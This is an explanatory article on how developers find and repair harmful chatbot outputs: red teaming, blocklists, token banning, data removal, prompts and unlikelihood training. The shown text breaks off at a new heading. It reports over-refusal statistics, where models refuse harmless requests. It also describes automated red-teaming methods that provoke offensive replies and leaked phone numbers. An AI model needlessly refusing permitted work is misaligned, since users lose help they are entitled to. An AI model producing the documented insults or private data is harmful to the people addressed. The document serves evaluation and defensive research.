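# Repairing harmful language model outputs: blocked phrases, data removal, conditioning prompts and unlikelihood training

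## How harmful outputs are found and the four repairs proposed for them

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. These models can produce insults, sexual remarks, strangers' phone numbers and other output that their developers do not want. When testing turns up such an output, the developers can change the model, or the software around it, to make the output rarer or impossible. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a post on the website of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, lists four such changes, each acting on a different part of the system: blocking certain phrases, removing the training data behind the output, adding to the text that the model receives before the user's message, and training the model to give the bad output a lower probability.

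### From prompt to next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a university textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens (the prompt, plus whatever it has already generated) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

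Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The software then picks one token at random according to these odds, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model generates a special end token. A harmful sentence results from a series of random draws, each of which changes the odds for the next, so the same question can get a harmless reply one time and an offensive one another time.

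Developers rarely sample from the whole vocabulary, because the many very unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of nonsense. But always taking the most likely token gives dull, repetitive text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced a compromise, nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. In the toy example, a share of 0.8 removes "that" and keeps the other three words, while a share of 0.95 keeps all four.

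Training determines a model's token probabilities by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the neural network from which it computes logits. Large models have billions of weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives real text and predicts each token in turn. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.8 if that probability was 0.44 and about 2.5 if it was 0.08. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure doesn't distinguish good text from bad, so it trains the model to predict insults in the data in the same way as any other text.

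Current models go through further stages of training, of which Jurafsky and Martin describe three: instruction tuning, on examples of requests with suitable responses; preference alignment, on pairs of responses of which people or another model preferred one; and reinforcement learning, on problems with checkable answers. The chatbot in DeepMind's 2022 work had none of these. It ran on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues had trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). When given the question "What am I thinking?", plain Gopher continued with something like a diary entry or blog post. To make it converse, Rae and colleagues put text before the user's message that described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant and gave the start of a sample dialogue. They called Gopher with this added text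 Dialogue-Prompted Gopher; its weights were unchanged.

### Finding failures with a second model

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly. Until 2022, people did most of this by writing provocative messages by hand. Manual work is slow and expensive, and people miss things. Microsoft had prepared its Twitter chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, yet in 2016 the company had to withdraw it within 16 hours, after users provoked it into racist and sexual tweets.

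In the paper behind the DeepMind post, which has the same title, Perez and colleagues used language models to search for harmful outputs. Their procedure has three steps.

1. One model writes test questions. The researchers gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list, "List of questions to ask someone", and let it continue. They cut each output after the first question mark, discarded those without one, and went on until they had half a million different questions.
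2. The target, Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, replies to each question.
3. A harm classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to be harmful, marks the replies. This one was a smaller Gopher of 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers had trained it further on conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots, with labels for the offensive turns. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a failure.

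The classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies, for a total of 18,444 failures. It marked only 2.3% of the questions as offensive, so an ordinary user could run into most of these failures by making small talk.

Perez and colleagues also tried to make the questions harder. They put earlier questions that had drawn offensive replies into the question writer's prompt as examples, trained the question writer further on such questions, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for offensive replies from the target. The reinforcement learning included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the table gives results for the strongest and weakest penalties. Self-BLEU, also in the table, measures how much the questions in a batch overlap in wording, so a lower figure means more variety.

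| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher with the list prompt alone | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Earlier failures as examples in the prompt | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Further training on earlier failures | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

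The 42.3% figure is less impressive than it looks, because 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", as in what you would do if you were invisible. The question writer had found one weak spot and kept returning to it. Anyone who based a repair on that batch would learn little about the rest of the chatbot's behaviour. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several later methods that address this problem by rewarding the attacking model for novelty or for differing from its past attempts.

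The reliability of the 18,444 figure depends on the classifier, which was right on 84.5% of the labelled conversations. The figure counts flagged replies, some of them surely false alarms, and leaves out offensive replies that the classifier missed. In one of the replies it scored as most certainly offensive, the chatbot suggests that the world would be better off had someone killed Hitler as a baby, a remark many readers would not object to. Perez and colleagues say that an inaccurate classifier should be used only to find candidates for a second check.

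For some harms, a simple pattern search can replace the classifier. The same researchers generated 100,000 questions about phone numbers and searched the replies for strings of digits in the right format; 3,206 replies contained one. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compares such rules with language models used as judges. A fixed pattern is accurate for exactly what it matches, but it can misjudge attacks that succeed in unexpected ways and refusals in unexpected words. A judge model can look for anything its instructions describe, though less consistently.

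### The four repairs and where each one acts

Red teaming gives the developer a set of detected failures, each consisting of an input and the harmful output the model gave in response. Perez and colleagues list four uses for these failures.

1. Block phrases that often turn up in harmful outputs. This acts at the output step, after the model has computed its logits. The software can rule out a token that would complete a forbidden phrase, or discard the reply and sample another. The weights stay as they were. A list of such phrases is a blocklist (the 2022 sources write "blacklist"), and "idiot" is one candidate that the red teaming supplied.
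2. Find offensive training text that the model quotes, and leave it out when training future versions. This acts on the training data, as with an offensive joke that the researchers traced back to Gopher's corpus. It does nothing for the model already in use, whose weights come from the old data.
3. Add an example of the desired behaviour to the prompt. This acts on the input text. The weights again stay the same, but every probability that the model computes now depends on a different beginning. The researchers suggested it after linking the chatbot's uneven treatment of social groups to the wording of its prompt.
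4. Train the model to give its original harmful output a lower probability for that input. This acts on the weights. The technique that the paper names is unlikelihood training, in which the loss falls as the model gives less probability to chosen bad tokens. Ordinary training pulls the probability of a text up; this pushes it down.

How quickly a developer can make a repair depends largely on where it is made. Editing a blocklist or a prompt takes no training. Unlikelihood training requires some further training of a finished model, and data removal has to wait for the next full training run, which is rare and expensive for a model of Gopher's size. Rae and colleagues favoured dealing with many harms after pretraining partly because mistakes made in pretraining are slow to correct, while views about what counts as harmful, and knowledge of how to prevent it, keep changing. Their second reason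 was that the right behaviour depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, but a translation program may have to translate it faithfully. They also said that whether a particular harm is best handled after pretraining is an empirical question. If the later repair fails, the mistake remains until someone trains a new model.

Perez and colleagues wrote in the post that harmful behaviour becomes easier to fix once the failures are known. This is plausible, but the main text of their 2022 paper proposes the four repairs without testing them. It reports no experiment in which the researchers blocked the phrases, cleaned the corpus or rewrote the prompt and then counted the offensive replies again. It lists unlikelihood training under future work and cites earlier studies that had used it, or something close to it, against repetition, self-contradiction and offensive replies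 in dialogue. Evidence on whether the repairs work, and on what else they damage, has to come from other studies.

### One failure, many relatives

These repairs overlap with general safety training, but each starts from a detected failure and is tested first on whether that failure has gone. General safety training uses a broad set of judgements about good and bad replies to try to improve the model's behaviour overall.

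*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an early example of the general approach. The researchers had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies out of several chatbots, the largest with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful. The researchers used choices like these to train a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness, and then used reinforcement learning to move a chatbot towards high-scoring replies. Larger chatbots trained this way were harder to attack. There was no such trend for plain language models or for models given only a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

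Ganguli and colleagues also drew their data from red teaming, but they measured success as an average over many attackers and topics. That average can improve without a particular bad reply being removed, and vice versa. Dialogue-Prompted Gopher also had no safety training of this kind, so a repair would have had more to fix there than in a present-day model that already refuses many harmful requests.

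A developer usually cares about the group of inputs a failing question belongs to, rather than the exact question. Perez and colleagues found such groups by averaging numerical representations of the words in each failing question, then using an algorithm to sort the questions into 100 clusters. Questions in one cluster asked what the chatbot would steal if it could escape, what it would do on a day without rules, and what it would do if it became invisible. In each case, the chatbot went along with an invitation to misbehave. Questions in another cluster asked for embarrassing or hilarious moments and drew vulgar answers.

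If one question leads to an offensive reply, similar questions probably can as well. The model computes every reply from the same weights and represents words of similar meaning by similar numbers, so similar questions tend to produce similar probabilities for the next token. Testers can miss some of these questions because replies are sampled. The pipeline generated one reply per question, so a question that gets an offensive reply one time in ten would look safe nine times out of ten.

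A repair that covers only the recorded cases can therefore look better than it is. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in tests of a model's defences. If nobody checks how many categories of attack a test covers, it is hard to tell a broad improvement from overfitting to a known set of attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) cites this kind of overfitting as a reason to train an attacking model and its targets against each other. The DeepMind researchers had listed a similar approach as future work.

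The size of a cluster of failures is a poor guide to its importance, because the model that writes the test questions tends to repeat certain kinds of question and rarely covers some subjects. A failure that appears a few times in half a million test questions may be much more common among real users, so Perez and colleagues advise examining small clusters as carefully as large ones.

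## How to tell whether a repair worked

A repair to a language model has to pass four tests:

1. The detected failure is gone. The model no longer gives a harmful reply to the input that exposed the problem.
2. Held-out failures are rarer. These are failures of the same kind that the developer set aside and did not use in making the repair.
3. The model still answers harmless requests, including those that resemble harmful ones.
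4. The model's text is still fluent, and it still does its other work as well as before.

It is easy to pass only some of the tests. A program that answers every message with "Sorry, I can't help with that" passes tests 1 and 2, and a model that nobody has repaired passes tests 3 and 4. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, a study of safety training, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) built something close to the always-refusing program as a control. They trained parts of a model only on a fixed refusal message, and the finished system refused almost everything. A judge model gave the system's replies about 5 out of 10 for informativeness, a neutral mark on their scale. This drawback was visible only because they scored informativeness separately from safety.

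### Counting harmful outputs

Chatbots sample their replies, so a question that has drawn a harmful reply can get a clean one by luck, even if the model hasn't changed. The developer therefore has to ask both the old and new versions each such question many times. After 30 clean replies in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate is still almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300, it falls to about 1%.

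When a developer tests a repair on held-out failures, holding out whole clusters of similar questions is a harder and more informative test than splitting the questions at random. Model-written test questions fall into clusters, so a random split puts near-copies of the same question on both sides. The repair then appears to generalise when it has only covered a slightly different wording.

The simplest measure for either test is the harmful-output rate, the share of replies that a person or a harm classifier marks as harmful. This rate depends heavily on the questions. When Perez and colleagues tested one chatbot with questions generated in different ways, the rates differed more than tenfold. Two rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of questions.

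A rate with one reply per question also says little about how bad things can get. Researchers who study toxicity (rude, hateful or threatening text) often draw many samples from each prompt and look at the worst. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, drew 25 short continuations for each of a set of prompts designed to provoke toxic text in 17 languages. Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, gave each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. From these scores they computed three figures:

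- Average toxicity is the mean score of all the continuations.
- Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages those maxima over the prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above the threshold of 0.5.

They then trained several models to prefer non-toxic continuations to toxic ones. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, average toxicity fell from 0.121 to 0.028, expected maximum toxicity from 0.502 to 0.157, and toxicity probability from 46.8% to 3.9%. Before training, mGPT's typical continuation was mild, but the most toxic of 25 was, on average, borderline toxic.

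Figures based on the worst sample depend on how many samples are drawn. If each sample had an independent 2.5% chance of being toxic, a set of 25 would include at least one toxic text 47% of the time, and a set of 10 would do so 22% of the time. Taking the maximum also makes the result more sensitive to scoring errors, because a harmless text that the scorer badly overrates will often have the highest score of the 25.

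### Why the scorer has to be independent

A harm classifier that guided a repair should not also be used to evaluate it. Suppose a classifier catches insults but misses politely worded bigotry, and the developer trains the model to make the flagged replies less likely. Insults become rare, but the probability they lose has to go to other replies, since probabilities add up to one, and some of it may go to the polite bigotry. Measured by that classifier, the model has improved greatly, and the measured improvement would be the same if the model had become entirely harmless.

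False alarms cause the opposite mistake. If the classifier tends to flag any mention of a particular religion, the repair will teach the model to avoid the subject, and this loss will improve the score. The problem is clearest with a filter that discards every reply the classifier scores at 0.5 or more. The harmful-output rate measured by the same classifier is then exactly zero, whatever the remaining replies contain.

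These errors are common enough to matter. The classifier that Perez and colleagues used was wrong on about 15% of labelled conversations. Adding a second classifier, trained on different data and preferably by a different developer, removes some of these errors. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models handle requests about biological research, used the majority label from three judge models made by companies whose products were not being tested. It compared finished models, but the same method would work equally well for testing repairs. Two classifiers trained on similar examples can still make the same mistakes, so people should also read a sample of the replies, as Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind did in 2021 to check automatic toxicity scores.

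### Fluency, variety and capability

Perplexity is the usual automatic measure of fluency. A scoring model, normally a different one from the model under test, reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

If the scoring model gave every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Garbled text contains many improbable tokens, so its perplexity is high.

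Li and colleagues found that perplexity rose after detoxification in all six models they tested. For mGPT, it rose from 18.74 to 23.68. Training with larger steps removed more toxicity but raised perplexity further, so detoxification appears to trade fluency for safety.

Part of that rise in perplexity may be harmless, however. One of their prompts opens with a threat to kill gay people. Before the training, mGPT continued with more threats; afterwards it continued "we're going to come together and say what we want", as if quoting a speaker in a news report. The new continuation is grammatical, but a scoring model trained on ordinary human writing gives it a lower probability, and hence a higher perplexity, because threats are usually followed by more threats. Perplexity can therefore rise when the repair changes the text as intended. The averages don't separate this effect from worse writing.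 Perplexity on harmless prompts is a cleaner test, because the repair isn't meant to change the direction of those continuations.

Perplexity can also make bad text look good. Text that repeats one sentence over and over is easy to predict, so its perplexity is very low. Researchers therefore usually report lexical diversity as well, often as the number of distinct words, or distinct runs of two or three words, divided by the total. "The cat saw the dog" has four distinct words out of five, a score of 0.8. In the same experiments, the single-word score of Aya-23, a model with 8 billion parameters, dropped from 0.509 to 0.428, while the smallest BLOOM model's score hardly changed. However, random words score very well on this measure. Scores also fall as texts get longer, because common words recur, so the texts being compared should be of equal length.

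Capability benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks with known answers, in subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Li and colleagues gave one of their models three such tests in four languages, and every score stayed within one percentage point of its old value, which is good evidence that the training had not broken the model in general. But ordinary benchmarks barely measure over-refusal, because their questions rarely touch on anything sensitive. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for example, rewriting the refusals in a model's safety training to reduce needless ones made a negligible difference on six standard benchmarks.

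When a benchmark touches on sensitive subjects, refusals get mixed up with ignorance. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares Anthropic's model with three others. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, 215 of which all three other models answered correctly. Counting only the questions it answered moved Fable 5 from last place to first on every benchmark where it refused often.

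Excluding refusals from the score also causes problems. On *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items, nearly all because of restrictions on cybersecurity content. Its score on the rest depends on which items it answered, so it cannot be compared with the score of a model that attempted everything. To compare a model before and after a repair, the developer can score both versions on the items that both answered and report the number of refusals with the result.

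### XSTest and OR-Bench

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. To measure it, someone must decide which requests are harmless and which replies are refusals. A harm classifier can't identify the refusals because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a needless refusal is itself safe text, and the classifier will correctly label it safe. Researchers instead search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", use a judge model, or read the replies themselves.

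*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first dedicated test of this kind, written largely by hand. The test has 250 safe questions, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense ("to execute a plan") or aim it at a harmless target (killing weeds in a garden). Others ask about events in video games, definitions of crimes, sensitive episodes in history, or the private details of fictional characters. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so the test also has 200 unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

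The researchers sorted the replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, such as refusing and then answering anyway. With its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chatbot, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%.

Those figures come from reading every reply. Automatic counting preserved the ranking of the five set-ups but changed the numbers. A search for stock phrases gave refusal rates of 48.4% for Llama 2 and 13.2% for GPT-4, partly because it counted expressions of sympathy as refusals, such as the "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" that opened GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster. When GPT-4 classified the replies, most of the partial refusals disappeared from the count. A developer should therefore use the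 same counting method before and after a repair, and be wary of comparing rates from different papers.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of the questions in *OR-Bench*. They had one model invent harmful requests and rewrite each into five harmless ones that still sounded suspicious. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. This yielded 80,000 safe prompts in ten categories, such as privacy, violence and self-harm. About 1,000 of them, each refused by at least three large or recent models, form a hard set. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

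Refusal rates on the hard set are far higher than a typical user would meet, because it includes only prompts that models had refused. The three voting models are among those tested, which may favour them. Some of the "safe" prompts are likely to be unsafe. Cui and colleagues estimate the share at 1.8%, assuming that a tenth were harmful before the vote. Models refuse harmful prompts more often, so selecting by refusal will tend to concentrate these mislabelled prompts in the hard set, where a model could lose marks for correctly refusing them.

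In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models on both sets of safe prompts in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one.

| Model | XSTest, safe prompts refused | OR-Bench hard set refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% |
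| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% |

The figures for Opus 5 leave out requests that Anthropic's separate classifier blocked, another 1.2% of XSTest and 17.4% of the hard set. Users get no answer whether the model refuses or the classifier blocks the request, so a fair test of a repair has to run on the whole system and count both.

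Jordan calls the older over-refusal tests "close to saturated", and on XSTest a rate of 0.4% is a single question. The test can no longer show which of two good models is better, but it can still detect damage, such as a repair that raises the rate from 0.4% to 5%. A good score is much weaker evidence than a bad one. Röttger and colleagues warned from the start that failing their test reveals a specific weakness but passing it does not necessarily show general strength, since the questions are short, single-turn and in English. *SSP-Bench* (2026) supports this warning, as it found a weak negative correlation between models' scores on XSTest and their scores on a freshly generated over-refusal test.

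### Better discrimination or readier refusal

Models that refuse harmful requests more often usually refuse harmless ones more often too. In 2024, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rates across 32 models, and *SSP-Bench* reports 0.84 for a newer group of models. So if a model refuses harmful requests more often after a repair, it may have become better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may just be more likely to refuse any request.

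Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception, separates these possibilities. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA (for "false alarms") the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

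c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.10) is −1.28. The formulas assume that each request has some level of apparent danger to the model, which refuses when that level passes a threshold. The levels for safe requests form one bell curve, and those for unsafe requests form another of the same width, further to the right. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The response criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centres, and the model refuses more readily when c is lower.

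Take an invented model that refuses 60% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d' is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and c is half of 1.03, or 0.51. The developer tries two repairs:

| | Unsafe refused (H) | Safe refused (FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Repair A | 80% | 23% | 1.58 | −0.05 |
| Repair B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

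Both repairs refuse the same share of unsafe requests, but Repair A has hardly changed d'. If the developer had only lowered the original model's threshold until it refused 23% of safe requests, it would have refused 79% of unsafe ones, one percentage point fewer than Repair A. Repair B refuses no more safe requests than the original model did.

The difference grows when most requests are safe. If 100 requests in 10,000 were unsafe and these rates held for all of them, either repair would stop 20 more unsafe requests than the original model. Repair A would also turn away 1,287 more harmless ones. The true number would probably be lower, since most everyday requests look nothing like the tricky ones in an over-refusal test.

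Real interventions can resemble either repair. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced Olmo-3-7B to begin its replies with "I'm sorry", and the model refused more of both the safe and the unsafe questions in XSTest. Röttger and colleagues did not calculate d', but it can be calculated from their counts of full refusals. For Llama 2, adding the original system prompt took c from −0.4 to −1.1 and left d' at about 3. For a small Mistral model, adding a safety prompt lowered c from 1.6 to 0.1 and also raised d' from 1.7 to 2.5. That prompt increased needless refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%, and that number alone would not show that the model had become better at separating safe questions from unsafe ones.

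Weidener and colleagues use a simpler measure, Youden's J, which is H minus FA. It doesn't assume bell curves, but shifting the threshold changes it more easily. In the invented example, J rises from 0.50 to 0.57 under Repair A, where d' barely changes. J is still far better than the refusal rate alone. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same biology prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best, although it ranked seventh by refusals. J for Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% lower than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting the riskier requests. J counts refusing the riskiest group as correct, which is debatable here because those prompts described legitimate research.

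Small tests make d' unreliable. When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth add half a refusal to each count and one request to each total. The highest possible d' then depends on the size of the test. A flawless model gets about 5.7 on the whole of XSTest, but only 3.6 on a single run of 20 safe and 8 unsafe questions. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-6 Astra (d' of 3.14), Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (4.08) on samples of only 28 to 30 XSTest questions, so these values are weak evidence of how the three models rank against the ten that answered 850 requests. The formulas also treat every reply as either a refusal or a non-refusal, so a model that declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest counts as not having refused.

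### Fitting the tests to the repair

Each of the four repairs has its own likely way of failing, and the held-out failures should be chosen to expose it.

A blocklist stops particular strings, so testers should try to get the same insult in other words, with misspellings and in other languages. The list acts on what the model writes, so they should also try harmless requests whose proper answer contains a listed word. If "idiot" is on the list, one of these should be about Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. Testers should also check fluency wherever the list blocks a word, because the software has just removed the model's most likely next token.

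Data removal requires training a new model, so there is no "before" version with the same weights to compare it with. A fair comparison needs two models of the same size and length of training, one trained on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. Otherwise, the effect of the filter can't be separated from other differences between two generations of a model. The tests should include requests to recognise or explain offensive language, since a model may learn to do this from the kind of documents that were removed.

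A conditioning prompt most needs testing in long conversations. The developer's text stays the same length while the user's messages accumulate after it, and some users will argue with it directly. XSTest has only single questions, and Gupta and Tanwisuth, who found that system prompts mostly move c, did not test the effect of earlier conversation. A good score on either test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave by the fortieth message.

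Unlikelihood training changes the weights and can alter the reply to any input, so it needs the widest set of tests: whole clusters of held-out failures, perplexity and diversity on ordinary prompts, capability benchmarks, and both halves of an over-refusal test. The developer should run them at several points during training. More training usually removes more of the bad output but does more damage elsewhere, and a single measurement at the end cannot show the best stopping point.

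## Blocking phrases during generation

Ordinary software, separate from the model, enforces a blocklist by comparing the model's text with the list and intervening when it finds a match. The developer can add or remove entries with immediate effect.

A blocklist matches strings of characters, whereas a harm classifier estimates from the whole text whether it is harmful. A developer might well block the phrase "an idiot", but the list would then stop the kind remark "You aren't an idiot" and let through "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote", an insult made entirely of ordinary words. A good classifier would do the opposite. The advantage of a blocklist is that anyone can read it and predict what it will stop. Developers also run blocklists over training data. The RealToxicityPrompts study of 2020 compared a word filter with several other repairs.

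### Four ways to enforce the list

Token banning sets the probability of a listed token to zero. Before sampling each token, the software replaces the banned token's logit with minus infinity, or with a very low number, and softmax redistributes the lost probability among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. Suppose a model has written "Hello, you old" and has a vocabulary of three words: "idiot" with probability 0.6, "fool" with 0.3 and "friend" with 0.1. Blocking "idiot" leaves a total of 0.4, so "fool" rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and "friend" from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The chance of an insult falls only from 90% to 75%.

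In general, if the listed insults have a total probability of b and the unlisted insults have a total probability of h, blocking the listed ones changes the chance of an insult from b + h to h/(1 − b). The new chance is zero only if the list covers every insult the model might use at that point, which is hard to ensure with a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

Backtracking removes a blocked phrase after the model has written it in full. The software checks the text after each token. When it finds a complete match, it deletes the phrase and samples a different token at the point where the phrase began.

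Resampling discards the whole reply and has the model write another. Perez and colleagues suggested resampling replies that contain quotation marks, because Dialogue-Prompted Gopher sometimes recited its training data. They found 1,709 replies that shared at least 13 consecutive words with a training document. The chatbot put the copied text in quotation marks in 393 of these replies, so the rule would have caught 23% of them.

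The last method replaces the reply with a canned answer, such as "Let's talk about something else." The user's message can also trigger one. The same researchers proposed a canned answer for users who ask for a quotation, which would have dealt with 106 of the 1,709 cases. A fixed text can't contain a new insult, so it is a sensible last resort when several regenerated replies in a row contain a listed phrase. But it doesn't help the user with what they asked.

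The methods give different results when a phrase has more than one token. Suppose a reply begins "You're" and continues with "an" 60% of the time and "my" 40% of the time. After "an", the next word is "idiot" 90% of the time and "angel" 10% of the time, and after "my" it is always "friend". The developer blocks the phrase "an idiot".

| Method | "an idiot" | "an angel" | "my friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
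| No block | 54% | 6% | 40% |
| Ban "an" everywhere | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ban "idiot" straight after "an" | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Backtrack to "an" and draw something else | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| Discard the reply and start again | 0% | 13% | 87% |

Banning "an" everywhere produces a polite reply here, but the chatbot can't use the word in any other sentence either. Banning "idiot" after "an" leaves "angel" as the only possible next word, so a reply that the model gave 6% of the time now appears 60% of the time. This is one way token banning damages fluency, because the software intervenes after the model has started writing the blocked phrase. Resampling keeps the acceptable replies in their original proportions, 6 to 40, but takes an average of 1/0.46, or about 2.2, drafts. Backtracking rewrites only two words.

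In a long conversation, the software should also keep blocked text out of the history that the model receives at the next turn. When Perez and colleagues had a second model hold conversations of up to 16 turns with the chatbot, each additional offensive reply in an unbroken run made another more likely. Hiding an insult from the user but leaving it in the model's input would therefore lose part of the benefit of blocking it.

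### Words made of several tokens

The same difficulty arises inside single words, because a model's vocabulary doesn't contain every word whole. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may build from the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" to block "catatonic" also stops the model from writing "cat" itself or any other word that starts with that token.

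The software could instead ban "atonic" only when it follows "cat". The model may then write "The patient was cat" and have to finish the word some other way, which leaves a misspelling or a sudden change of subject. Backtracking avoids both problems because it acts only after the whole word has appeared, and then removes all of it.

Because of capital letters and spaces, a model often uses different tokens for a word at the start of a sentence and in the middle of one, so a token ban needs an entry for each version. A program that searches the finished text can ignore capitals.

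### What blocking the flagged phrases would cost

To find candidates for a blocklist, Perez and colleagues identified the 100 noun phrases in Dialogue-Prompted Gopher's replies that most often occurred in an offensive reply. They published figures for four of them. The last column below, calculated from those figures, gives the number of harmless replies that a block would remove for every 100 offensive ones.

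| Phrase | Replies containing it that were offensive | Harmless replies lost per 100 offensive ones |
|---|---|---|
| "an idiot" | 82.2% | 22 |
| "stupid questions" | 58.6% | 71 |
| "this joke" | 47.6% | 110 |
| "invisibility" | 46.3% | 116 |

Blocking "an idiot" seems a reasonable trade-off for a chatbot that makes small talk. Blocking "invisibility" would remove more harmless replies than offensive ones, and it might not remove the offence. When asked which superpower it would like, the chatbot chose invisibility because it is "useful to be able to spy on other people". The spying is the problem, and with the word blocked, the chatbot could still ask to be invisible, or to read minds, for the same purpose. Blocking "this joke" has a similar weakness, because the phrase introduced jokes, such as one about a dyslexic man who walks into a bra, that the chatbot could tell without it.

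Even so, 46.3% is more than 12 times the average rate of 3.7%, so it makes sense to check a reply containing "invisibility" again, with a second classifier or a human reader, rather than block it.

These estimates are rough because they rely on the researchers' fallible classifier and cover replies to only one set of conversation-starting questions. In a chatbot that teaches literature, far more of the replies containing "an idiot" would be harmless. Choosing the 100 phrases with the highest rates also favours those that scored high by chance, especially rare phrases.

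The percentages also don't measure what share of all failures a block would prevent. If "an idiot" had appeared in 200 replies, blocking it would have removed about 164 of the 18,444 failures. A useful list therefore needs many entries, and automatic red teaming can supply some that people miss. Of the 100 phrases, 37 never appeared in paid workers' conversations with chatbots.

Blocking by pattern makes more sense when the string itself is harmful, as with a private phone number. The 3,206 replies with phone numbers contained 2,790 different numbers, of which 479 were in the training data. About 200 of those belonged to helplines, including suicide prevention and poison control, so blocking all phone numbers would sometimes keep a helpline number from someone who needed it. Perez and colleagues found that the chatbot sometimes cited helplines correctly, especially those that appeared more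 than 1,000 times in the training data. When it gave a number that appeared fewer than 100 times, it almost always did so in the wrong context, for instance by presenting the number as its own. They recommended blocking numbers that are rare in the training data, which a program can do without understanding the conversation.

### A large test of token banning and backtracking

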